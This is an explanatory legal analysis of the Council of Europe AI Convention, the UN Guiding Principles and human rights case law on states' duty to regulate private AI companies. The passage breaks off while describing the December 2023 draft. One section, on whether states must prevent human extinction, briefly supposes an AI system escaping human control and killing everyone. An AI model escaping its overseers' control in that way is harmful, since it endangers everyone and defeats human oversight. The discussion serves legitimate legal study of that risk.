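# The Council of Europe Convention on AI and the State Duty to Regulate Private AI Companies

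## What are the Convention and the UN Guiding Principles, and whom do they bind?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty on the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in its field. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that applies it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the Guiding Principles) are 31 principles on what states and companies should do about the harm that business does to people. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and they have less legal force than the Convention.

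Private companies build most of the advanced AI systems now in use, but neither document puts a legal duty directly on them. The Convention's duties fall on states and the EU. The Guiding Principles set expectations for companies, but these are not legally binding. Whether the two documents cover harm from AI systems that act on their own for long periods, including unintended harm, therefore depends largely on what states must do about the companies.

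### How a human rights treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds only its parties, and companies cannot become parties to the Convention. Most of its operative articles begin with "Each Party shall", where a party is a state, or the EU, that has ratified it. As is usual for human rights treaties, each party promises to make its own law meet certain requirements, and a national statute, regulator or court then binds companies. A person harmed by a company's AI system therefore cannot normally sue the company for breaking a human rights treaty.

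Human rights lawyers divide what a state owes into duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters' commentary on the Convention, uses the same division. The report helps with interpretation but is not authoritative. A state respects rights when its own bodies do not violate them, for instance when its police do not use face recognition to track peaceful protesters. It protects rights when it stops others from violating them, such as an employer whose screening software rejects women. It fulfils rights by taking further steps, such as funding a regulator whose staff can examine that software. The duty to protect is the one that concerns private AI companies. Lawyers call it a positive obligation because a state can breach it by doing nothing.

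The drafters intended the Convention to apply each party's existing obligations to a new technology, not to create new human rights. It covers only the effects of AI that bear on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This scope is broader than it may sound, because those rights include the right to life.

### Where the Convention came from and what is in it

Work began in 2019, when the ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) started examining whether such a treaty was feasible. It adopted its final paper, on the possible elements of a legal framework, in December 2021. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, then instructed CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to draft a binding text based on the organisation's human rights standards and "conducive to innovation".

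The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the Convention with the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. US participation mattered because many of the leading AI developers are American companies. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

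The text, as published by the Council of Europe (2024), has 36 articles in eight chapters:

- Chapter I states the purpose, defines an AI system and sets the scope, including the different treatment of public authorities and private actors in Article 3.
- Chapter II obliges parties to keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations and to protect democratic institutions and public debate.
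- Chapter III lists principles that each party must build into its own approach: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.
- Chapter IV deals with remedies, including enough information for people to contest a decision and an authority to which they can complain.
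- Chapter V requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and asks each party to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.
- Chapter VI governs how parties carry all this out, from non-discrimination to public consultation and digital skills, and preserves any stronger protection that exists elsewhere.
- Chapter VII creates a Conference of the Parties, to which each party must report within two years of joining, and requires each party to have an independent oversight mechanism at home.
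- Chapter VIII holds the final clauses on amendments, disputes, entry into force and withdrawal.

The word "framework" in the Convention's title indicates that its rules are general and that more specific instruments may later supplement them. These rules leave parties considerable discretion. Many articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters explained in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report that existing measures may suffice just as well as new ones. Guidance, case-law and even non-binding measures can count. Under Article 1, measures should also vary with the severity and probability of the harm. On the drafters' reading, a state with general laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety might comply without passing an AI-specific statute, provided those laws were adequate.

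### Which systems and activities count

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or other outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. To keep terms consistent across countries and instruments, the drafters took this wording from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had revised in November 2023. The definition excludes simpler software that only executes rules people wrote in full, but because objectives can be implicit, a system can qualify even if nobody wrote down its goal.

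The Convention's duties attach to "activities within the lifecycle" of such systems. The drafters deliberately gave no closed list of these activities, but they offered eight examples:

1. planning and design
2. collecting and processing data
3. development, including fine-tuning an existing model
4. testing, verification and validation
5. supply
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

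These stages can overlap or start again when a system changes substantially. The aim was to cover everything from design to retirement, whoever does it, so a developer's choices during training can matter as much as a customer's use of the finished product. (Article 3 takes some research and development back out.)

The Convention mentions autonomy only briefly. Article 2 notes that AI systems differ in "their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", but no article sets a level of autonomy above which extra duties apply. The Convention therefore has no separate legal category for highly autonomous systems, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a current example of such a system. A programmer can give it a bug report, and it will read the relevant files, change the code, run the tests and revise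 its changes when a test fails. The programmer may look only at the result.

A credit-scoring model that gives a bank clerk a number is also an AI system under Article 2, but its output takes effect only when a person acts on it. An agent such as Codex can act on its own output, so it may cause harm through a step that nobody chose or saw.

### Is the Convention in force?

The Convention is not yet in force, according to the latest available record. Article 30 requires five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and one ratification.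 That ratification was by the EU, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced it on 15 May 2026. The most recent signature is Albania's, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded on 15 June.

Four ratifications are therefore missing, and the EU's member states are unlikely to supply them. The Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the EU's member governments and has no connection to the Council of Europe, concluded in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that "only the Union should become a party". The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. At least three more must come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

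Under the EU decision, the European Commission should propose letting the member states join too if the EU fails to obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. But the Conference settles its rules of procedure only after the Convention enters into force, so this fallback is unlikely to help it do so.

Switzerland is preparing to ratify the Convention, but slowly. The government aims to have a draft ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, before a bill goes to parliament (Burkhalter, 2026, *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*). According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the government was still basing its approach to AI on the Convention in late October. Even if four suitable states ratified in December 2026, the Convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

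Some web pages wrongly report that the Convention entered into force in 2025. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner's news item *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and names the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified. The treaty record shows no ratification by any of the four, and France has not signed.

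Signature alone commits a state to little. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty about how treaties work, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It need not pass laws, report to anyone or set up an oversight body. The United States and the United Kingdom, which signed the AI Convention on the day it opened for signature, are in this position.

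A party that has ratified the Convention but is waiting for others to ratify owes much the same interim duty, so the Convention's substantive duties do not yet bind the EU either. Companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow its AI Act, the regulation through which the EU plans to implement the Convention. The Act is EU law, so it would bind them even if the Convention never took effect.

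### The Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles followed an earlier set of norms for companies, which a UN expert body drafted in 2003 in language that sounded binding and which governments declined to adopt. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed the political scientist John Ruggie to develop an alternative. After six years of research and consultation, he produced a text that the Human Rights Council endorsed without a vote.

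It has three parts, usually known as pillars:

- The state duty to protect: states must protect people within their territory or jurisdiction from abuse by companies, through policy, legislation, regulation and the courts.
- The corporate responsibility to respect: companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address the harm in which they are involved. This applies to companies of every size and sector, whether or not the state where they operate does its own job.
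- Access to remedy: people whom a company has harmed should be able to obtain redress through courts, through other public bodies or through complaint procedures that companies run themselves.

The Guiding Principles are not binding law and, as the text states, are not intended to create new obligations under international law. They use "must" for states, which already have these duties under human rights treaties, and "should" for companies, which do not. Investors, customers and campaigners can publicly press a company to follow the Principles, but a court cannot find it liable for ignoring them unless a legislature has written the expectation into a statute, as the French parliament did for large companies in 2017. The Principles do not mention AI, which was hardly a concern for human rights lawyers in 2011, but they cover AI companies because they apply to all companies.

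### Two meanings of due diligence

"Due diligence" can mean a duty of states or a process that companies should follow, and the two are easy to confuse. For a state, it is a standard of conduct. The test is roughly whether the authorities knew or should have known of a risk, and whether they took reasonable steps against it with the means they had. A state that falls short has breached its own obligation, but international law does not make it responsible for everything that companies do on its territory. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, an internal process for finding, preventing, tracking and reporting their effects on people's rights, though a company that neglects it does not breach a treaty.

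Suppose a company sells an AI agent that contacts, interviews and rejects job applicants without anyone approving each decision, and the agent rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones. The company's diligence depends on whether it looked for this effect before and after release, and what it did after finding it. The state's diligence depends on whether discrimination law covered the agent, whether a regulator had the power and staff to inspect it, and whether anyone acted on complaints.

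The answers can differ, since a careful company may operate in a country with no effective law on the matter, and a company may hide what it knows in a country that has good law and enforces it. In the second case, the harm alone does not put the state in breach. A state can also link its duty to the company's responsibility by making human rights due diligence compulsory, as one of its own reasonable steps. A company that skips it then breaks national law.

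## Did states already have a duty to regulate companies that build and use AI?

States already had a general duty to regulate companies that build and use AI. Human rights treaties much older than the Convention oblige states to protect people from dangerous private activities, with no exception for AI companies. These treaties apply whether or not the Convention enters into force, and nothing in the Convention reduces what they require. But none of them mentions AI, so lawyers have to work out what the duty involves from cases about other dangers, such as a violent stalker, a rubbish tip and heatwaves.

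The most detailed case law comes from the European Court of Human Rights (the Court), which applies the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) to every member state of the Council of Europe. Article 2 of the ECHR protects the right to life. Article 8 protects private and family life, and the Court has long read it to cover serious environmental harm to people's health and well-being.

### A known threat to particular people

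In 1986 the headmaster of a London school noticed that one of his teachers, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Over the following year Paget-Lewis followed the boy's friend home and changed his own name to include "Ahmet" and "Osman". The school spoke to the police several times. Someone repeatedly vandalised the family's home and car. On 7 March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father, Ali. The family argued that the police had ignored clear warnings.

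The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), accepted that Article 2 can require the authorities to protect one private person from another. The family had to prove that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and that they failed to take steps within their powers that could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The British government argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard could breach the duty. The Court rejected that standard as too rigid, but added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police.

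The family lost on this point because the European Court of Human Rights found no decisive stage at which the police knew, or should have known, that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. A psychiatrist had interviewed Paget-Lewis three times without finding him mentally ill, and no evidence linked him to the vandalism. English judges have since read the test strictly. *Failure to remove claims* (2022), an article by the London barristers' chambers Deka Chambers, quotes an appeal ruling that the test in *Osman* referred to "a very high degree of risk".

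Suppose an AI company warns the police that a user has been using its chatbot to plan the killing of a named neighbour. The police then know of a risk to an identified person, so the *Osman* test applies. The test is much less useful when a system might harm any one of its millions of users, because nobody can identify the victim in advance.

### A dangerous activity

The duty to regulate begins before anyone is in immediate danger. The leading case concerns a rubbish tip that opened in the early 1970s in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. People built homes around it without permission. In May 1991, experts appointed by a Turkish court reported that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion of methane from decomposing waste. Four local councils received the report that month, and three applied to have it set aside. Nobody installed a system to extract the gas. On 28 April 1993, the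 methane exploded, and a landslide of refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people.

Maşallah Öneryıldız took Turkey to the European Court of Human Rights after losing close relatives. In *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court held that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives states a primary duty to set up laws and institutions that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must suit the activity and the level of risk to human life. They must cover its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and compel everyone concerned to take practical safety measures. The public should have access to information about the danger, and the state needs procedures for finding technical faults and human errors. If people die, the state must also investigate and, in serious cases, prosecute.

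The Court found that Turkey had breached Article 2. Turkey had safety regulations, but the tip had never met the technical standards, and there was no coherent system of supervision to make the responsible bodies act. The government pointed to the city's limited resources and its larger plans for waste disposal. The Court agreed that states have wide discretion in difficult social and technical matters, but considered that a gas-extraction system could have been effective without costing too much. A state can therefore breach the duty by failing to enforce good rules, as well as by having none.

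The duty covers "any activity, whether public or not" that could put life at stake, according to the summary of the case by InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law. So it makes little difference that public authorities ran the Istanbul tip, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. It matters more that, almost two years before the explosion, the Turkish authorities had a report describing how one could happen, where, and who was at risk. An AI case could be similar if inspectors found that the software controlling a chemical plant sometimes overrode the plant's safety limits. Regulators will rarely have such precise information about a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks. It is an open question whether training or running such a model is in itself a "dangerous activity".

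### A risk to the whole population

Climate change presented the Court with a risk that has no single source and affects everyone to some degree. In 2016 more than 1,000 Swiss women of retirement age formed an association, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz. They argued that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions and that heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025, *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*). Two Swiss courts dismissed their complaint without examining its substance.

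In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It held that a state's primary duty is to adopt, and apply in practice, rules capable of mitigating the existing and potentially irreversible future effects of climate change. It did not decide whether Article 2 also applied.

The Court gave states little discretion over whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, but wide discretion over how to reach them. It would check whether the authorities had:

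- set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget, or an equivalent limit on future emissions
- set intermediate targets
- produced evidence of whether they were meeting the targets
- kept the targets up to date
- acted in good time and consistently

Switzerland had no carbon budget or comparable limit, and it had missed its own target for 2020.

One judge, Tim Eicke, dissented, arguing that the majority had created obligations with no basis in the text of the ECHR or the intentions of the states that made it, and that elected bodies should decide climate policy. Wewerinke-Singh thinks the Court reduced this problem by not dictating an emissions target. Switzerland's official response was closer to Eicke's view. It included a complaint of "judicial activism", according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. Switzerland nevertheless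 paid the association's costs and took part in the process for carrying out the judgment.

The judgment matters for AI because AI can also spread risk thinly across a population. After *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a government cannot assume that it has no duty to regulate merely because a danger has many causes and no identifiable victims. The Court could measure Switzerland's performance against the findings of the UN's climate panel, the Paris Agreement and the country's own targets, but AI policy has no equivalent standards. No treaty limits how capable or risky an AI system may be, and researchers do not agree on how to measure the danger. The Court also stressed that it was adapting its approach to the special features of climate change, so it may not extend that reasoning to other risks.

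Some of the Court's requirements would be easier to apply to AI. In environmental cases, it expects governments to carry out appropriate studies before making complex decisions, give the public access to the results and let those affected take part. It could ask the same of a government deciding how to regulate AI, even if it could not say how much regulation was enough.

### The UN covenants

Similar duties apply far beyond Europe under two UN treaties from 1966, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. For each covenant, a committee of independent experts monitors what states do and publishes interpretations called general comments. General comments are not binding, but courts and governments often rely on them.

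The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil and political covenant, stated in General Comment 31 (2004) that states fully meet their obligations only if they protect people from private persons or entities as well as from their own agents (quoted in International Commission of Jurists, 2015). The Committee limited this duty to rights that can apply between private parties. The right to life is clearly one of these, but the right to vote, for example, mainly concerns the state.

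The Human Rights Committee went into more detail in its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. States must protect life by law from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private entities, and a state may breach this duty even if nobody dies. The measures must be reasonable and not place a disproportionate burden on the state. The Committee gave private transport companies, hospitals and security firms as examples of businesses that need continuous supervision. This duty would cover a hospital that lets an AI system set drug doses, without any change to the covenant.

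This test is easier to meet than the one in *Osman*, because a threat can be reasonably foreseeable without being immediate, and the Committee did not require an identified victim. But *Osman* concerned emergency action by the police. Much of General Comment 36 concerns the laws and institutions a state should have in place beforehand, and in that respect it is closer to *Öneryıldız*.

The other covenant covers rights such as work, health, education and social security, which AI can affect without threatening anyone's life. In General Comment 24 (2017), on business activities, its committee stated that governments must effectively prevent companies from infringing these rights, including by adopting laws that require human rights due diligence. In the committee's view, a state can be responsible for harm it did not foresee if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. An automated system that wrongly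 cuts off disability benefits would be an obvious case for such laws, whether a ministry or its contractor runs it.

Some countries are bound by only one of the covenants. The United States has ratified the civil and political covenant, and China has ratified the economic and social one. Companies in these two countries develop most of the leading AI models, and neither country is a party to the ECHR.

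### Guiding Principles 1 to 10

The first ten Guiding Principles explain what the duty to protect means for a government's dealings with business. Principle 1 uses "must", but the other nine use "should" because they give policy advice as well as describing existing law.

- Principle 1: States must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies.
- Principle 2: States should make clear that they expect companies based in their territory or jurisdiction to respect human rights wherever they operate.
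- Principle 3: States should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, review whether those laws are adequate and fill any gaps. They should also make sure that company law does not get in the way, give companies guidance and, where appropriate, require them to report on their effects.
- Principles 4 to 6: States should take extra steps with companies that they own, control or substantially support. They should oversee companies that provide public services, and promote respect for human rights among their suppliers.
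- Principle 7: States should help companies avoid involvement in abuses in areas affected by conflict.
- Principles 8 to 10: States should make sure that all their departments act consistently with human rights. They should keep enough freedom to regulate when they sign investment treaties and contracts, and should not abandon these commitments when they act through international organisations.

Principle 3 matters most for a new technology, because a law that was adequate in 2011 may be inadequate for software that acts by itself. Its commentary recommends a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. A government can therefore combine, for example, compulsory incident reports with voluntary technical standards. Principles 4 to 6 also give governments ways to influence AI companies without passing a new law. A health ministry that buys a diagnostic system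 can require testing and access to records in the contract.

According to the commentary on Principle 2 of the Guiding Principles, however, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, nor does it generally forbid them to do so if they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction.

The UN committees later went further. General Comment 24 calls on states to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control. The Human Rights Committee considers that states must regulate corporate activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere.

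If an American company supplies a Kenyan hospital with an AI tool that decides which patients to treat first, Kenya must protect the patients, because they are on its territory. Under the Guiding Principles, the United States should tell the company to respect human rights in Kenya too, but it has no general duty to regulate the company's activities there. The Human Rights Committee reads the covenant as imposing such a duty if the tool's effect on patients' lives is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The US government has long rejected that reading, maintaining that the covenant requires a state to protect only people who are both on its territory and under its jurisdiction.

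### Must states prevent human extinction?

Some AI researchers fear a much larger harm, in which people lose control of a very capable system and it kills everyone. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of this risk, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. The three legal scholars, who teach at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, observe that existing AI laws, including the Convention, do not specifically address extinction. They derive the duty from more general rules:

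1. The risk is uncertain, but it is not zero, and extinction would be irreversible. In a 2022 survey, over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
2. The precautionary principle applies to such risks. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states faced with threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Treaties have since applied similar ideas to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, so the principle is no longer purely environmental.
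3. Precaution can oblige states to act, as well as permit them to. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked it to the duty of due diligence, which it applied wherever there were "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from private companies, and also from threats that are not human. The Strasbourg court has applied it to a natural disaster, so it should also cover an AI system that has escaped human control.
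5. The threat does not have to be certain or imminent. The Human Rights Committee has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats to life, and in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
6. States must therefore assess the extinction risk and regulate AI development. They need the kind of framework that *Öneryıldız* requires for dangerous activities, covering matters such as licensing, security and supervision.

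Druzin and colleagues invite others to work out what the regulation should contain, but they suggest that developers should have to understand the dangers of their products, including any risk of extinction, before putting them on the market. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

### How strong is the argument?

The legal status of precaution is doubtful. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle of international law. The 2011 law of the sea opinion mentioned only "a trend" towards customary status, and some scholars think the principle does not extend beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite these views, mostly in footnotes, but conclude that support for a broader principle is strong enough. Their case for applying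 precaution to AI would be easier to accept as a proposal for how the law should develop than as a description of current law.

However, they may not need the general principle. *Öneryıldız* already requires states to regulate dangerous activities according to the level of potential risk, and the Human Rights Committee's test covers any reasonably foreseeable threat to life. A court could rely on either without deciding the status of precaution outside environmental law.

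Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis also argue that regulating AI now would sacrifice substantial and certain benefits to avoid speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures. They add that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. These arguments give governments a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they do not show that the law requires them to.

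It is harder to say whether extinction from AI is a foreseeable risk in the legal sense. Governments know about the concern. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a government can know that experts are worried without knowing that a particular danger is real.

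*Daniel Billy* also gives the argument only limited support. The Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders who complained, but not their right to life. One reason was that 10 to 15 years left time for protective measures. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to prevent an AI catastrophe with no known date, although waiting is harder to justify if the danger might become impossible to control.

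Specific evidence would make a stronger case than a survey of researchers' opinions. If a company's tests showed that its model could guide an untrained person through making a lethal virus, and the company had sent the results to the government, officials who did nothing would be in much the same position as the Istanbul councils in 1991. The duty to regulate is therefore easier to establish for particular dangerous capabilities than for the general risk of extinction, even though the same regulation might reduce both risks.

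Jurisdiction also limits this duty. On the day of the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, the Strasbourg court dismissed a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other states. It held that being affected by the other states' emissions did not by itself place the applicants within those states' jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, someone in Portugal probably could not use the ECHR to challenge the United Kingdom's failure to regulate an AI company in London.

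This limit matters less for extinction than for most cross-border harm, because everyone in the United Kingdom would be among the victims. The British government would owe them protection whatever it owed to people abroad. Portugal would also owe its residents protection. It could not inspect the London company, but it could control how people use the company's systems in Portugal and press other governments to act. Druzin and colleagues regard cooperation between states as part of the precautionary duty, but that does not give one state the power to regulate companies in another.

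Finally, even a state with a clear duty can choose how to fulfil it. The Strasbourg court does not normally tell governments which measures to adopt, so it would be unlikely to order a licensing system for AI or a pause in development. A government might argue that criminal law, product liability and safety tests were enough. A court could examine whether the government had studied the risk, set up a workable framework and enforced it. Light regulation would probably be acceptable if the government had chosen it after careful study, but hard to defend if it had never looked into the danger.

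## What does the Convention require states to do about private companies?

Article 3(1) of the Convention requires each party to address the risks that private companies create with AI, but generally lets the party decide how. Parties must apply the whole Convention to public bodies and the companies that work on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the Convention's substantive rules, or take "other appropriate measures".

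### Which companies count as acting for the state?

Article 3(1)(a) of the Council of Europe Convention requires each party to apply the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines public authorities to include every public-law body, from supranational organisations to municipalities, and private persons when they exercise official powers. A company acts on behalf of an authority when the authority delegates its responsibilities to the company or directs it to act, for instance under a contract to provide a public service.

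Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this rule with the general law of state responsibility. Under that law, a private body's conduct counts as the state's own if national law empowers the body to exercise governmental authority, or if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a city hires a company to decide who receives housing benefit, and the company uses an AI system to do so, the decisions are legally the city's and the Convention still applies to them.

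The same company can fall under both parts of Article 3(1). If it also sells its software to private landlords, who use it to choose tenants, that activity falls under Article 3(1)(b), the rule for other private actors. Stoyanova expects disagreement about what acting on behalf of an authority means, and the Explanatory Report adds to the uncertainty by mentioning public procurement in general. A health ministry that buys a chatbot must apply the Convention to its own use of it. But the developer probably trained the underlying model for thousands of customers before the ministry placed its order, so it would be hard to describe that training as an activity on the ministry's behalf. Much of what the leading AI developers do therefore falls under Article 3(1)(b).

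### "Apply" and "address"

Each party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from the AI activities of these other private actors, in a manner that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. This duty is as binding as the first, under which a party must apply the Convention and so satisfy each of its articles. But the text does not specify what a party must do to address a risk, only that it must do something.

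The two rules also differ in what a state is responsible for. A harmful act by a company working for a public authority can be the state's own breach, but for other companies the state is responsible only for failing to take adequate measures.

Article 3(1)(b) gives parties two ways to fulfil the duty:

- Under the first option, a party applies the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors.
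- Under the second option, it takes other appropriate measures to address the risks and impacts.

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent that phones people with overdue loans, negotiates repayments and reports defaulters to a credit agency, without an employee approving each call. A state that had chosen the first option would need measures covering the agent under every relevant article. It would have to provide for transparency and oversight suited to the risk (Article 8) and ensure that debtors could complain to an authority if the agent significantly affected their rights (Article 14). It would also have to seek to ensure that debtors knew they were talking to a machine (Article 15) and, where appropriate, require testing before first use (Article 16).

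A state that had chosen the second option could rely on its consumer credit law and a code of conduct written by lenders, as long as these addressed the risks. Other parties could not object merely because the code did not require lenders to tell debtors that the caller was a machine.

### The declaration

Each party must announce its choice in a declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe when it signs or when it deposits its ratification. According to the Explanatory Report, these declarations are meant to provide legal certainty and transparency, and the Secretary General will share each one with the other parties immediately.

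Parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected parties that did not apply the Convention's rules to companies to develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolved. But they set no deadline, and this expectation appears only in the Explanatory Report, which is not authoritative. Article 3 also does not prevent a party from switching from the first option to the second.

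Whichever option it chooses, a party "may not derogate from or limit the application of" its international human rights obligations. A government therefore cannot use its declaration as a defence if someone accuses it of breaching the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) or a UN covenant.

### What is the least a state can do under the second option?

In paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters wrote that addressing risks is "not merely acknowledging those risks". They considered that Article 3(1)(b), because it refers to the Convention's object and purpose, incorporates all of Article 1, including the duty to adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures. A national AI strategy that only described the dangers would not meet this duty.

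According to the same paragraph, a party does not necessarily have to pass new laws. It can use other appropriate measures, "including administrative and voluntary measures". Elsewhere in the report, the drafters mention industry agreements that help companies regulate themselves.

It is less clear whether a party could rely on voluntary measures alone. The text does not rule this out, but Article 1(2) requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and probable the harm is. A voluntary code might be enough for software that recommends films, but it would be much harder to defend for an agent that can break into computer networks, especially if some of the main developers had refused to sign it. Even so, the drafters left each party to balance the competing interests, taking into account its existing regulation, the particular features of the private sector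 and its national agenda for AI.

Taken together, the Convention and the Explanatory Report suggest that a party choosing the second option must at least:

- assess the risks that companies' AI activities pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the drafters considered the starting point for any decision about measures
- adopt or maintain measures that do something about those risks, with stronger measures for more severe or more likely harm
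- cooperate with the other parties
- report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about private actors
- continue to meet its other human rights obligations

The last requirement may be the most demanding, but what it requires depends on which other treaties the party has joined. For states bound by the ECHR, a purely voluntary code would not meet the standard in *Öneryıldız*, the case about the Istanbul rubbish tip, if a court accepted that the AI activity was dangerous. The ECHR does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan. If they ratified the Convention and chose the second option, their minimum obligations would depend on the UN covenants they have joined and on their own law. The US government also reads its covenant obligations narrowly. The second option could therefore require least of the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

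Switzerland is considering voluntary measures to implement the Convention. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting on implementation that focused on measures such as voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards. Switzerland is also preparing legislation, so these measures may supplement binding rules instead of replacing them. It signed the Convention without a declaration and has until ratification to make one.

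### How different are the two options?

Stoyanova finds the difference between the two options hard to pin down. The first implies that a state will hold companies to requirements like the Convention's own, perhaps through private law that uses concepts such as human dignity and reliability. The second seems to give states more discretion, but the drafters' explanation of what counts as a measure covers all of Article 3(1)(b) without separating the options. Under either option, the Convention reaches companies only through states, so she argues that it imposes positive obligations on states to regulate private actors, including by preventing harm.

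The wording of Chapters II to VI supports her view. Existing or non-binding measures can also satisfy many of their articles, and some articles require a party only to "seek to ensure" a result. A party that chose the first option could do less about AI companies than an ambitious party that chose the second.

The choice still affects how easily others can criticise a party's performance. Under the first option, the Conference of the Parties or a national parliament can check what the government has done about companies under each article, and a missing complaints procedure would be a specific failure. Under the second, critics have to argue that the party's measures as a whole do not address the risks, and the government can answer that it chose different but adequate means.

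### How the drafts changed

The negotiators introduced this division later, according to Stoyanova's account of the published drafts. The first draft, from June 2022, and a revised version from early 2023 covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Both used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", which allowed them to regulate companies directly. They also gave "AI subjects", the people whom a system affects, specific rights, such as the right to see the relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know that they were dealing with an AI system.

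These provisions had largely gone by July 2023, when the committee published the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Stoyanova regards this as the point when the negotiators gave up direct regulation of private actors, one of several changes that lowered the level of protection. But the July draft did not exclude companies. Its article on scope no longer mentioned who was responsible for an AI system, and it covered the design, development, use and decommissioning of any system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

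An explicit division first appeared in the Council of Europe draft of December 2023, which offered three versions of the article:

- Version A applied the Convention to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, again without distinguishing between public and private actors.
- Version B applied it to public authorities and entities acting for them. For private entities, parties would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
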